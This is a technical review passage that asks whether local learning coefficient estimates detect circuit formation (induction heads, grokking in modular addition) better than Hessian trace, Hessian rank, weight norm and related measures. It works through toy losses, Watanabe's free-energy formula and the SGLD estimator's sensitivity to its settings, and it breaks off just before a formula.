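# Learning coefficients and simpler geometric measures as detectors of circuit formation in neural networks

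## What is being compared, and what counts as detecting a circuit?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures roughly how much a neural network's weights can shift, at a given moment in training, without raising its error. Researchers estimate it at many points in a training run, and its rises and falls have often coincided with the formation of new internal structure. Other measures also rise and fall during training. Most of them are older than the LLC, and some need no extra computation. Testing whether the LLC adds anything to them requires networks in which someone has established by other means what formed and when.

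### Landscapes, checkpoints and circuits

A neural network computes its output from an input using many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps to reduce the loss, a score of how wrong the outputs are. Every setting of the weights has a loss, so we can picture a loss landscape in which each setting is a place and its loss is the height of the ground there. Training moves downhill on this landscape. Around any place, the ground may rise steeply in some directions, gently in others and not at all in the rest. Researchers call a place degenerate when many of its directions are flat or nearly flat. More degenerate places have a lower local learning coefficient (LLC).

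A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one step of training. Xu (2026) notes in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* that the Pythia project released 154 checkpoints for each size of its language models, from random weights to the end of training, so that others could study what changes in between.

Most of the networks studied are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Successive layers add to these numbers using attention heads, which carry information between token positions, and blocks of neurons called MLPs, which process each position separately. A circuit is a set of these components that together carry out an identified computation. Researchers confirm a circuit by intervening on it, for example by deleting a head's output and measuring how the predictions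 change.

A change in the LLC is evidence that something in the network changed, but it doesn't indicate what. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) therefore argue in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that a fair test needs a mechanism known independently of the geometry. They built such a case, a bracket-matching circuit in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. Most of the field relies on two older cases from much smaller networks.

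### The measures

| Measure | What it records at a checkpoint |
|---|---|
| LLC | How much room the weights have to move nearby without raising the loss, as estimated by a sampler that takes small noisy steps around the checkpoint |
| Loss curve | The loss itself, usually on text or data held back from training |
| Weight norm | The overall size of the weights |
| Hessian trace | The total curvature of the landscape at that place, summed over all parameters |
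| Hessian rank | The number of directions in which the landscape curves at all |
| Fisher information | How fast the network's predictions change as each weight moves |
| Effective rank | How many independent directions a weight matrix, or a set of internal activations, really uses |

The Hessian measures and the Fisher information describe the same neighbourhood of a checkpoint as the LLC, so they are its closest alternatives. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) calls the Hessian rank an "intuitively reasonable measure of effective dimension", which is close to how people describe the LLC. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) tracks the Hessian trace, a proxy for average local curvature, alongside the LLC. The loss curve and the weight norm don't directly measure the neighbourhood of a checkpoint, but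 they take almost no compute.

### The induction circuit

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, supplied the best-known case. Suppose a text has already mentioned a rare surname that consists of token A followed by token B, and A now appears again. A good guess for the next token is B. Two attention heads in different layers can make that guess together:

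1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, copies into each position information about the token just before it. The position that holds B now also carries the information "A came before me".
2. An induction head, in a later layer, starts from the second A, attends to the position that carries this information, and raises the probability of B.

The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. In a standard transformer, the circuit needs two layers, because a single head computes its attention only from the two tokens it compares and has no access to the tokens before them.

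Three markers follow from this account. The prefix-matching score tests for the induction head. The experimenter feeds the network $s$ random tokens and then the same tokens again, so that knowledge of ordinary language is no help, and records how much attention each repeated token pays to the token that followed its earlier copy. In the form that Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, use, the score of one head is

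$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\,i+1}$$

where $A_{s+i,\,i+1}$ is the attention from position $s+i$, where token $i$ appears for the second time, to position $i+1$. A perfect induction head scores 1. (Definitions vary a little. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, describe their version as attention to the earlier A, not to the B after it, which may be a slip of wording, since they take the score from Olsson and colleagues.)

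The previous-token score is the average attention a head gives to the token immediately before the current one, and it tests for the circuit's other half. The in-context-learning score measures the behaviour of the whole network. It is the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. A more negative score means the network makes better use of what it has already read.

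In transformers with more than one layer, Olsson and colleagues found that some heads' prefix-matching scores rose sharply between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Over the same period, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, and the loss curve showed a small bump. None of this happened in the one-layer model.

Coincidence in time is weak evidence of cause, and deleting the heads afterwards only partly strengthens it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that such a deletion shows that the finished network needs the head, but not that the head's formation produced the ability. To test the effect of formation, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each position's key, the vector that other positions match against, could blend in the key of the position before. With this change, one layer is enough for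 induction. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than they did without the change.

Later work has narrowed the interpretation of the in-context-learning score. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied twelve language models and found that the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt depends mostly on a different kind of head from induction heads. In models above a billion parameters, deleting induction heads but keeping the other kind reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as deleting random heads. Yin and Steinhardt call the old score "token-loss difference". Şahin and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model without any loss on positions that an induction head could predict, which were 31.7% of all tokens. Its accuracy at repeating random sequences ended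 66% below that of an ordinary model, but on 34 few-shot tasks that copying cannot solve, it averaged 19.5%, against the ordinary model's 20.6%. So the score mainly tracks copying. It is still useful for dating the induction circuit, since that circuit does the copying, but a measure that follows the score has not necessarily detected in-context learning in general.

### The Fourier circuit and grokking

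Grokking is a jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered one such network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where sums wrap round to zero at 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and applied weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights. The network soon fitted the training pairs perfectly while failing on the rest. After around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set), its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

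The finished network adds by rotation. For a frequency $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, the embedding turns the inputs $a$ and $b$ into sines and cosines of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$. The attention and MLP layers combine these with the school identity

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

and its counterpart for the sine, with $x = w_k a$ and $y = w_k b$, which yields the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$. The output layer then gives each candidate answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which peaks when $c$ is the right answer. The network does this at five key frequencies ($k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the results, so that the waves reinforce one another at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

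The evidence for this account is unusually strong. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies in the network's output, the loss fell by 70%. When they removed the ten directions in the MLP's activations that carry those frequencies, the loss rose above that of uniform guessing. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also finds a Fourier-based algorithm in two-layer networks, and describes how weight decay prunes the frequencies that the solution does not need.

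The reverse engineering gives two markers. Restricted loss is a checkpoint's loss when only the key frequencies are kept in its output, and it falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed. Removing them barely raises the loss of a network that has only memorised its pairs, because memorisation spreads over many frequencies, so a rise in excluded loss means that the network has come to rely on the circuit.

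Nanda and colleagues used these markers to split the run into memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400), circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) and cleanup (9,400 to 14,000). During circuit formation, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test loss dropped only during cleanup, when weight decay removed the remains of memorisation. The sudden improvement on test data known as grokking therefore came thousands of epochs after the circuit started to form.

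### Five tests of detection

Using the markers requires understanding the circuit first. Restricted loss even requires the key frequencies of the finished network, so nobody can compute it during training. Hoogland and colleagues present the LLC as an alternative that needs no such knowledge. The weight norm and the Hessian trace share this advantage over the markers, so it is not a reason to choose the LLC over them. It would not be surprising if several of these measures reacted when a circuit forms. Olsson and colleagues remarked in 2022 that the induction transition "must correspond to some very large feature in the loss landscape". It is more useful to compare how well each measure reacts, which can mean five different things.

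A measure passes the timing test if it changes when the circuit forms. This is the easiest test to pass and the one that papers report most often. How strong this evidence is depends on the number of checkpoints and on what counts as a change. Olsson and colleagues concede that a coincidence is less surprising in their large models, for which they had only about 15 checkpoints. Hoogland and colleagues look for training steps at which the smoothed LLC curve goes flat, and the steps they find vary with the amount of smoothing and the spacing of the checkpoints.

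The measure should give no signal when no circuit forms. One-layer transformers are a control for induction, and modular-addition networks without weight decay or another regulariser are a control for grokking, since Nanda and colleagues found that they never generalise. The training method of Şahin and colleagues is a better control in one respect, because it suppresses induction without changing the architecture. At step 5,000 their altered model repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.5% for a model trained with the same number of tokens masked at random. False positives are still hard to prove in a language model, because a change with no known cause may come from a circuit that nobody has identified.

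A measure leads if it changes before behaviour does. Modular addition is the natural place to test this, because the circuit grows for a long stretch while test loss does not move. The markers used by Nanda and colleagues do lead the jump in test performance, but they say these markers give no general way to predict when it will come.

A measure detects a circuit's *location* if it points to the right component, which is possible only for measures that can be computed for each head or layer. The reference circuit used to judge this is itself imperfect. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a small transformer in which several induction heads formed. Deleting any one of them barely changed accuracy because the others compensated, and even deleting the strongest lowered it by only about one percentage point. The heads in a circuit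 can also change during training. In three models of about a billion active parameters, Xu found that the set of induction heads at formation and the set at the end of training shared only about a third of their combined members. A measure that singles out a head at step 3,000 should therefore be checked against the circuit at that step.

*Practicality.* The measure runs in a reasonable amount of computing time and without being tuned to give the expected result. Tuning is the subtler problem, particularly for the LLC, because someone must choose the settings of the sampler used to estimate it.

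A hypothetical training run shows how the tests can give different results. A two-layer language model trains for 20,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 500 steps. The prefix-matching score of one second-layer head rises between steps 6,000 and 8,000, and the in-context-learning score starts to improve at step 7,000. A one-layer model trained on the same data serves as a control.

Measure A is one number for the whole network and takes very little compute. On the two-layer run, its curve bends at step 6,500, inside the window and before the behaviour appears, so it passes on timing, lead and compute. It fails on location because a single number can't show where in the network a circuit forms. A also bends at step 6,500 in the one-layer model, where no induction head can form. Something that both runs share, perhaps a scheduled change in the learning rate, therefore moves A at that step. Its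 timing on the two-layer run was a coincidence, so its lead over the behaviour isn't evidence of detection either.

Measure B is computed separately for each head. It stays flat in the one-layer model and for every head of the two-layer model except the correct one, where it climbs from step 7,500. B passes on timing, silence and location, but fails on lead because behaviour had begun to improve 500 steps earlier. If B depends on a sampler, and the experimenter tried twelve settings and kept the one whose curve best matched the prefix-matching score, the three passes are weak evidence. B may still be a good detector, but showing this would require fixing the settings in advance and repeating the test on a fresh run.

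## What can a learning coefficient register that curvature, rank and weight norm cannot?

The LLC can differ from curvature, rank and weight norm even for loss functions of one or two weights, which are small enough to work out by hand.

### Volume scaling

Take a local minimum $w^*$ of the loss $L$, a point where no nearby setting of the weights does better. Choose a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ and measure the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum:

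$$V(\varepsilon) = \int_{w \in B,\; L(w)-L(w^*) < \varepsilon} \varphi(w)\, dw$$

Here $B$ is a small ball around $w^*$ and $\varphi$ is a prior, a weighting over settings that can be constant for now. As the tolerance goes to zero, the volume shrinks like

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log (1/\varepsilon)\big)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. The multiplicity $m$ is a whole number, and when it is 1 the logarithm disappears. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), which introduced the weight-refined LLC, describes $\lambda$ as the number of extra bits needed to specify a nearby setting when the tolerance halves. If $\lambda = 1$, halving the tolerance halves the volume, so specifying the setting takes one more bit. If $\lambda = 1/4$, halving the tolerance removes only about 16% of the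 volume.

The LLC does not depend on the constant $c$. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, a blog post arguing for the LLC, defends this choice by arguing that the exponent, unlike the volume, does not depend on an arbitrary cut-off. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) instead estimates the local volume, including the constant.

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives a recipe for finding $\lambda$ exactly. One changes coordinates until the loss is a product of powers $u_1^{k_1}u_2^{k_2}\cdots$ times a factor that is never zero. This change of coordinates also multiplies the volume element by some $u_1^{h_1}u_2^{h_2}\cdots$. Then $\lambda$ is the smallest value of $(h_i+1)/k_i$, and $m$ is the number of coordinates that tie for it. The loss $w^4$ already has this form, so $\lambda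 = 1/4$. For $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the substitution $w_1 = u$, $w_2 = uv$ gives $u^2(1+v^2)$ with volume element $|u|\,du\,dv$, so $\lambda = (1+1)/2 = 1$.

### The measures side by side

| Loss | Point | Low-loss region | λ | Hessian trace | Hessian rank | Squared weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | (0, 0) | disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$ | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| $100(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ | (0, 0) | disc of area $\pi\varepsilon/100$ | 1 | 400 | 2 | 0 |
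| $w^4$ | 0 | interval of length $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $w_1^2w_2^2$ | (0, 0) | cross of area about $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(ab-1)^2$ | (1, 1) | strip of width about $1.41\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | 1/2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| $(ab-1)^2$ | (10, 0.1) | strip of width about $0.20\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | 1/2 | 200.02 | 1 | 100.01 |

Multiplying the round bowl $w_1^2+w_2^2$ by 100 makes the low-loss disc a hundred times smaller at every tolerance. Because this factor is the same at every tolerance, the exponent doesn't change, although the trace rises from 4 to 400. Ji and colleagues describe a practical consequence of this insensitivity. Suppose a model's output has mean $s\theta$ and unit variance, with $\theta$ trained to 1. The LLC is 1/2 for any nonzero $s$, but deleting the weight changes the predictions by $s^2/2$, which can be negligible or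 enormous. The trace is $s^2$, so it is proportional to this change, while the LLC reflects only that the weight is constrained.

The loss $w^4$ has second derivative $12w^2$, which is zero at the minimum, so the Hessian's trace and rank are both zero, as they would be if the loss did not depend on $w$. But the loss does rise, though more slowly than a parabola near the minimum, and its learning coefficient is $\lambda = 1/4$. For $w^6$, trace and rank are also zero, but $\lambda = 1/6$. Only the LLC distinguishes these functions, because trace and rank depend only on second derivatives.

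Redundancy can produce the cross-shaped loss $w_1^2w_2^2$, as Ji and colleagues show. Suppose a network with weights $a$ and $b$ outputs $a+b-ab$, is trained to output 1, and has reached $a=b=1$. Setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero makes it 0. Each weight is a complete backup for the other, much like the induction heads that Singh and colleagues found compensating for one another. The output equals $1-(1-a)(1-b)$, so the squared error is $(1-a)^2(1-b)^2$, which is the cross centred on (1, 1). Every second derivative is zero there. An LLC restricted to one weight is also zero, since changing that weight while the other stays at 1 never changes the loss. Of these measures, only the joint LLC, which is 1/2, detects the pair.

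The same loss also shows a limitation of the LLC. Away from the centre of the cross, at $(w_1, w_2) = (1, 0)$, the loss curves in one direction, with trace 2, rank 1 and $\lambda = 1/2$. Moving to the centre lowers the trace and rank to zero but leaves $\lambda$ unchanged, while the multiplicity rises from 1 to 2. So the LLC and the Hessian rank can also differ because the rank detects a change that the LLC misses.

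### Moving along a valley

The loss $(ab-1)^2$ describes the smallest two-layer network, which multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$ and should return the input unchanged. Every point on the curve $ab=1$ does this perfectly, so (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function. The Hessian trace on this curve is $2(a^2+b^2)$, twice the squared weight norm, which makes it about fifty times larger at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1). The low-loss strip is also about seven times narrower at (10, 0.1), but its width shrinks like $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ at both points, so the learning coefficient $\lambda$ is 1/2 at both.

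In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) turned this observation into an objection to flatness measures in general. Many researchers had proposed that flat minima explain why networks do well on new data. Dinh and colleagues considered networks that use the rectifier, which passes positive numbers through and sets negative ones to zero. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number $\alpha$ and dividing the next layer's by $\alpha$ leaves such a network's output unchanged for every input, but it shrinks the Hessian's block for the first layer by a factor of $\alpha^2$ and enlarges the block for the next by the same factor. By choosing $\alpha$, one can make the largest eigenvalue, and with it the trace, as large as one likes at any minimum where the Hessian is not zero. This rescaling is one example of a reparametrisation, a different set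 of coordinates for the same family of functions.

Measuring the volume at a fixed tolerance does not solve the problem. Dinh and colleagues proved that in these networks the connected low-loss region around every such minimum has infinite volume. In the toy case, the strip around $ab=1$ has width close to $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}/a$ at large $a$, and integrating that width over all $a$ gives an infinite area. The definition of the LLC keeps the volume finite by restricting it to a ball $B$.

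A smooth, invertible change of coordinates multiplies small volumes near a point by a factor that stays between two positive constants, so it can change $c$ but not the exponent $\lambda$. The exact rank of the Hessian $H$ at a minimum doesn't change either. Rescaling turns $H$ into $DHD$, where $D$ is an invertible matrix, and $DHD$ has the same rank as $H$. Away from a minimum, a general change of coordinates adds a term that involves the gradient, so the rank can change. In practice, people compute rank as the number of eigenvalues above a threshold, and this number can change even at a minimum because rescaling can move many eigenvalues across any fixed threshold.

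There are two replies to the objection. One is to repair the curvature measures, as *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) attempts. The other is that the coordinates never change within a single training run, so the objection may have little force when the aim is to date a circuit. The second reply is partly right. Dinh and colleagues were attacking an explanation of generalisation, and *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) likewise finds that sharp and flat models can both generalise perfectly in synthetic tasks. But training can itself move a network along a valley. Weight decay would pull the toy network from (10, 0.1) towards (1, 1), the point on the curve with the smallest norm. The trace would fall from 200 to 4 and the squared norm from 100 to 2 while the function stayed the same, so both measures would change greatly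 although no circuit had formed. Experiments are needed to show how far real networks move along valleys in this way.

### The free-energy formula

The exponent matters in statistics because of a theorem by Sumio Watanabe, the founder of singular learning theory, which studies models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Suppose a learner starts from the prior $\varphi$ and updates on $n$ data points by Bayes' rule. The probability that it assigns to the region around $w^*$ is proportional to

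$$Z_n = \int_B e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on the data. The free energy is $F_n = -\log Z_n$, so regions with lower free energy are more probable. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) gives Watanabe's result for large $n$ as

$$F_n \approx nL_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O(1)$$

where $O(1)$ stands for terms that do not grow with $n$. The middle terms follow from volume scaling. A setting whose loss is much more than $1/n$ above the minimum contributes almost nothing to the integral, so what counts is the volume at tolerance $1/n$, which is about $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$. Taking minus the logarithm gives the formula.

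The formula implies a tradeoff between accuracy and simplicity that shifts toward accuracy as data accumulate. Suppose solution A has a loss 0.001 higher than solution B and an LLC lower by 10. At $n$ = 10,000, B's lower loss gives it a free-energy advantage of 10, while A's lower LLC gives it an advantage of 92, so A is far more probable. At $n$ = 1,000,000, the advantages are 1,000 and 138, so B is far more probable. They are equal near $n$ = 117,000. This tradeoff is the theoretical reason for expecting learning to proceed in stages, with jumps in the LLC between them. However, the theory concerns Bayesian learners, and ordinary training is not Bayesian updating. In *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), which introduced the local version of the coefficient, Lau and colleagues expect it to be useful outside the Bayesian setting but write that whether its link with generalisation holds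 there is unknown.

Weight norm enters the free energy through the prior. If $\varphi$ is a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in each direction, $-\log\varphi$ contributes $\lVert w^*\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$. This contribution does not grow with the data, so it belongs to the $O(1)$ term. The scale of the curvature is also part of that term, since multiplying the bowl by 100 adds $\log 100$, about 4.6, however large $n$ is.

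The norm term does not depend on $n$, but it can still be large. With $\sigma = 1$, it is 1 at the point (1, 1) and 50 at (10, 0.1), and a difference of 1/2 in $\lambda$ would need about $10^{42}$ data points to outweigh that gap. The theorem also assumes a prior that stays fixed as $n$ grows. Textbook weight decay adds a fixed multiple of the squared norm to the average loss. The exponent contains the average loss multiplied by $n$, so the penalty grows in proportion to $n$, faster than $\lambda\log n$. The formula is therefore a poor reason to ignore the norm in networks trained with strong weight decay, including the grokking ones.

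### The Hessian-rank bound

The Hessian rank is the one rival with a proven relation to the LLC. At a local minimum,

$$\operatorname{rank} \nabla^2 L(w^*) \le 2\lambda$$

Wang and colleagues sketched the argument in a footnote to their paper on the weight-refined LLC, and Muta and Imaizumi proved it in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*. The proof has three steps:

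1. Let $r$ be the rank. A smooth change of coordinates splits the loss above its minimum into a sum of $r$ squares plus a remainder that depends only on the other coordinates. The remainder is never negative and has no second-order part. The LLC is unaffected, because it survives reparametrisation.
2. Dropping the remainder can only lower the loss, which enlarges the low-loss region and can only lower the exponent.
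3. The $r$ squares that are left have an exponent of $r/2$, so the original exponent was at least that.

The parameter count gives an upper bound, since $\lambda$ is at most half of it. The Hessian rank gives a lower bound, though *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* originally called it an upper bound on complexity and was later corrected.

Muta and Imaizumi work through a network with two weight matrices that maps 3 inputs to 10 outputs through 2 hidden units, when the target needs only one hidden unit. They take three settings of its 26 weights, all of which fit the target perfectly:

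| Setting of the spare hidden unit | λ | 2λ | Hessian rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights zero, output weights not | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| Output weights zero, input weights not | 10.5 | 21 | 21 |
| Both zero | 7 | 14 | 12 |

The ranks here follow from their formulas. When both sets of weights are zero, 12 directions have ordinary curvature and contribute 6 to $\lambda$. The loss also depends on the product of the spare unit's input and output weights. This dependence has no second-order term at zero and contributes the remaining 1. Kurumadani finds the same kind of excess in networks with smooth, curved activation functions, where his upper bound on the LLC is half the rank of the Fisher information plus a term for redundant hidden units. With one input, one output and one spare unit, that term is 1/2, because the loss near zero behaves like $w_1^2w_2^2$.

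The theorem requires the loss to be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Muta and Imaizumi also estimated the LLC in small networks and compared it with the Hessian's eigenvalues. With GELU, a smooth activation function, the number of large eigenvalues was roughly at most twice the estimated LLC. With ReLU, which has a kink, the results did not clearly support this bound.

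### Where theory predicts agreement, and where a gap

Ji and colleagues prove that $\lambda$ is exactly half the rank if the number of independent ways in which the weights can change the predictions is constant in a neighbourhood of the point. In that case, an LLC curve adds no information to an exact rank curve. The assumption fails at crossings such as the centre of $w_1^2w_2^2$, so networks with spare or redundant units are the places to look for a gap between $\lambda$ and half the rank.

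The learning coefficient of a single component can also differ from half its Hessian rank, even when the two are equal for the whole network. Ji and colleagues give the loss $(y+x^2)^2$, which has rank 1 and $\lambda = 1/2$ at the origin. Freezing $y$ at zero, as one freezes the rest of the network when estimating the LLC of a single attention head, leaves $x^4$, which has rank 0 and $\lambda = 1/4$.

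No comparable bound relates $\lambda$ to the size of the trace. Both should usually rise when a new circuit forms, because predictions come to depend on weights that did not matter before. If the circuit then grows stronger along directions that the data already constrain, the trace should increase while $\lambda$ stays the same.

The weight norm has no local relation to the learning coefficient $\lambda$. The losses $w_1^2+w_2^2$ and $(w_1-5)^2+w_2^2$ have the same $\lambda$, trace and rank at their minima, but the squared norm is 0 at the first minimum and 25 at the second. When the norm and the LLC move together in training, the cause must be the way the network trains, most likely weight decay, and they may not move together in a run trained differently.

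These predictions concern the exact $\lambda$, which is defined at a minimum of the loss, in the limit as the loss tolerance goes to zero. Checkpoints are rarely at a minimum. Ji and colleagues get around this by measuring how far the model's outputs move from the checkpoint's own, which makes any checkpoint a minimum by construction. The limit is harder to deal with, because a sampler works at a nonzero tolerance. For the loss $0.001w^2+w^4$, the exact $\lambda$ is 1/2, but the squared term that determines this value is the larger term only where the loss is below about two millionths. At larger tolerances, the width of the low-loss interval scales with an exponent of about 1/4, and a sampler would return that value instead.

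## What does the estimator compute in practice, and are the alternatives cheaper?

Nobody can compute λ exactly for a trained transformer, so an LLC curve plots estimates from a sampler. These estimates depend on several sampler settings. The weight norm and the Hessian trace require fewer choices, and the weight norm takes far less time to compute.

### From the free energy to a sampler

The estimator in *The Local Learning Coefficient* starts from the free-energy formula. If one drops the smaller terms and solves for λ, the result is $(F_n - nL_n(w^*))/\log n$. The loss $L_n(w^*)$ at the checkpoint is easy to compute, but the free energy $F_n$ requires an integral over millions of weights. Watanabe showed in 2013 that an average can stand in for this integral. One flattens the Bayesian posterior by multiplying the loss term in its exponent by $\beta = 1/\log n$, known as the inverse temperature.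 The average of $nL_n$ over this flattened distribution matches the free energy in its leading terms. Lau and colleagues add a term that keeps the weights near the checkpoint, so they sample from

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

and their estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right).$$

The estimator samples weights near the checkpoint, averages the rise in loss relative to the checkpoint, and multiplies that average by $n\beta$. The localisation strength $\gamma$ controls how far the samples move from the checkpoint.

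This average returns the exponent because of how volume scales with loss. If the volume of settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is $c\,\varepsilon^\lambda$, the density of settings with loss $\varepsilon$ above the minimum is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}$. Sampling weights this density by $e^{-n\beta\varepsilon}$, which gives a gamma distribution with mean $\lambda/(n\beta)$. Multiplying this mean by $n\beta$ gives $\lambda$.

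The sampler therefore works at a loss tolerance of about $\lambda/(n\beta)$. With a million data points, $n\beta$ is about 72,400. For the loss $0.001w^2+w^4$, a typical sample then has a loss of about four millionths, where the quartic term is larger than the squared term. Even a perfect sampler would return about 0.29 instead of the exact learning coefficient of 1/2.

To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise:

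1. Start at the checkpoint's weights $w^*$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a small batch $B$ of data.
3. Change the weights by
$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{2}\left[n\beta\nabla L_B(w) + \gamma(w-w^*)\right] + \sqrt{\eta}\,\xi,$$
where $\eta$ is the step size and $\xi$ is random Gaussian noise. The first term moves the weights downhill, the second pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and the noise spreads them out.
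4. Repeat many times, recording the batch loss at each step.
5. Discard the early steps, known as burn-in, and average the rest. Subtract the loss at the checkpoint and multiply by $n\beta$.

One run of this procedure is called a chain, and the steps it keeps are called draws. Running several chains from the same checkpoint shows how much the result varies. For a two-layer language model with 3.4 million weights, Lau and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 draws each. To estimate a weight-refined LLC, the procedure moves only the weights of the chosen component.

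### How the settings cause errors

Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. If it is too small, the chain doesn't spread out in the time available and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors accumulate until the estimate is far too high or the computation overflows. As a diagnostic they borrow the acceptance probability of a related method, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which rejects steps with large numerical errors. SGLD rejects nothing, but the probability still indicates how large its errors are, and they recommend an average between 0.9 and 0.95. (The paper advises raising the step size when the probability is below this range and lowering it when it is above, which is the wrong way round.)

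The right step size depends on the model. Lau and colleagues used $5\times10^{-7}$ for networks of about a thousand weights and $2\times10^{-8}$ for networks of a hundred million. Even among networks of similar size, one step size produced a wide spread of acceptance probabilities because the local geometry differed. This makes it hard to track the estimate over training. Estimates at different checkpoints are comparable only if the settings stay the same, but the geometry changes during training, so settings that suit training step 1,000 may not suit step 50,000.

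A chain also has to be long enough to settle, which takes roughly $1/(\eta(n\beta\mu+\gamma))$ steps in a direction with curvature $\mu$. With the settings Lau and colleagues used for networks of a million weights, this is about 280 steps for $\mu = 1$ and about 28,000 for $\mu = 0.01$. They ran 50,000 steps and discarded the first 90%. They recommend waiting until the recorded loss is flat, since even a slow rise can mean the estimate is far too low.

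According to a formula that Ji and colleagues derive for unfinished chains, if no direction has had time to settle, each one contributes in proportion to its curvature, so the estimate is a multiple of the Hessian trace. In their sweep of a billion-parameter Pythia model, the loss was still rising during the last 60 draws in about 90% of cases. Averaging only those draws, instead of all the steps, gave estimates typically 1.9 times as large but barely changed the ranking of the model's components, with a median correlation of 0.994 between the two versions.

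The localisation strength $\gamma$ also requires a compromise. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) says the sampled region should be large enough to capture the volume of the local minimum without including its neighbours. If $\gamma$ is too large, the pull towards the checkpoint overwhelms the gradient and the samples no longer reflect the landscape. Lau and colleagues recommend values from 1 to 10 for chains that run into problems, although they used 100 for their language model. Ji and colleagues found that, under standard settings, Pythia's weights drifted so far that its predictions changed.

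An exact λ is always positive, but an estimate can be negative. This happens when the samples have a lower average loss than the checkpoint, either because the checkpoint isn't at a minimum or because the chain has wandered into a deeper valley. Ji and colleagues solve a case with one weight $u$, where the checkpoint is at $u=0$ and the loss $\frac12(u-b)^2$ has its minimum at $u=b$. With $n\beta = 100$ and $\gamma = 1$, their formula gives 0.495 for $b = 0$, about zero for $b = 0.1$ and −1.5 for $b = 0.2$. Lau and colleagues suggest stronger localisation (a larger $\gamma$) as one remedy. It can keep a chain out of a neighbouring valley, but in this example raising $\gamma$ to 1,000 only changes the estimate for $b = 0.2$ from −1.5 to −0.3.

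Training checkpoints are rarely at a minimum, so this matters for every LLC curve. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) still apply the estimator throughout training in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, the journal version of their paper on LLC curves, and report stable estimates if the localisation is strong enough. A useful curve needs stable estimates, but stability doesn't show that they are close to any true λ.

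### What the estimate measures when the loss is quadratic

Suppose that the loss near the checkpoint is exactly quadratic, with Hessian eigenvalues $\mu_i$. Write $\tau$ for $n\beta$ and $r^2$ for $1/\gamma$, so that $r$ is roughly how far a weight would wander if the loss did not constrain it. In each eigenvector's direction, the samples follow a Gaussian with variance $1/(\tau\mu_i + 1/r^2)$. The average rise in loss is $\mu_i/2$ times this variance. Multiplying by $\tau$ and adding up the directions gives the formula that Ji and colleagues use:
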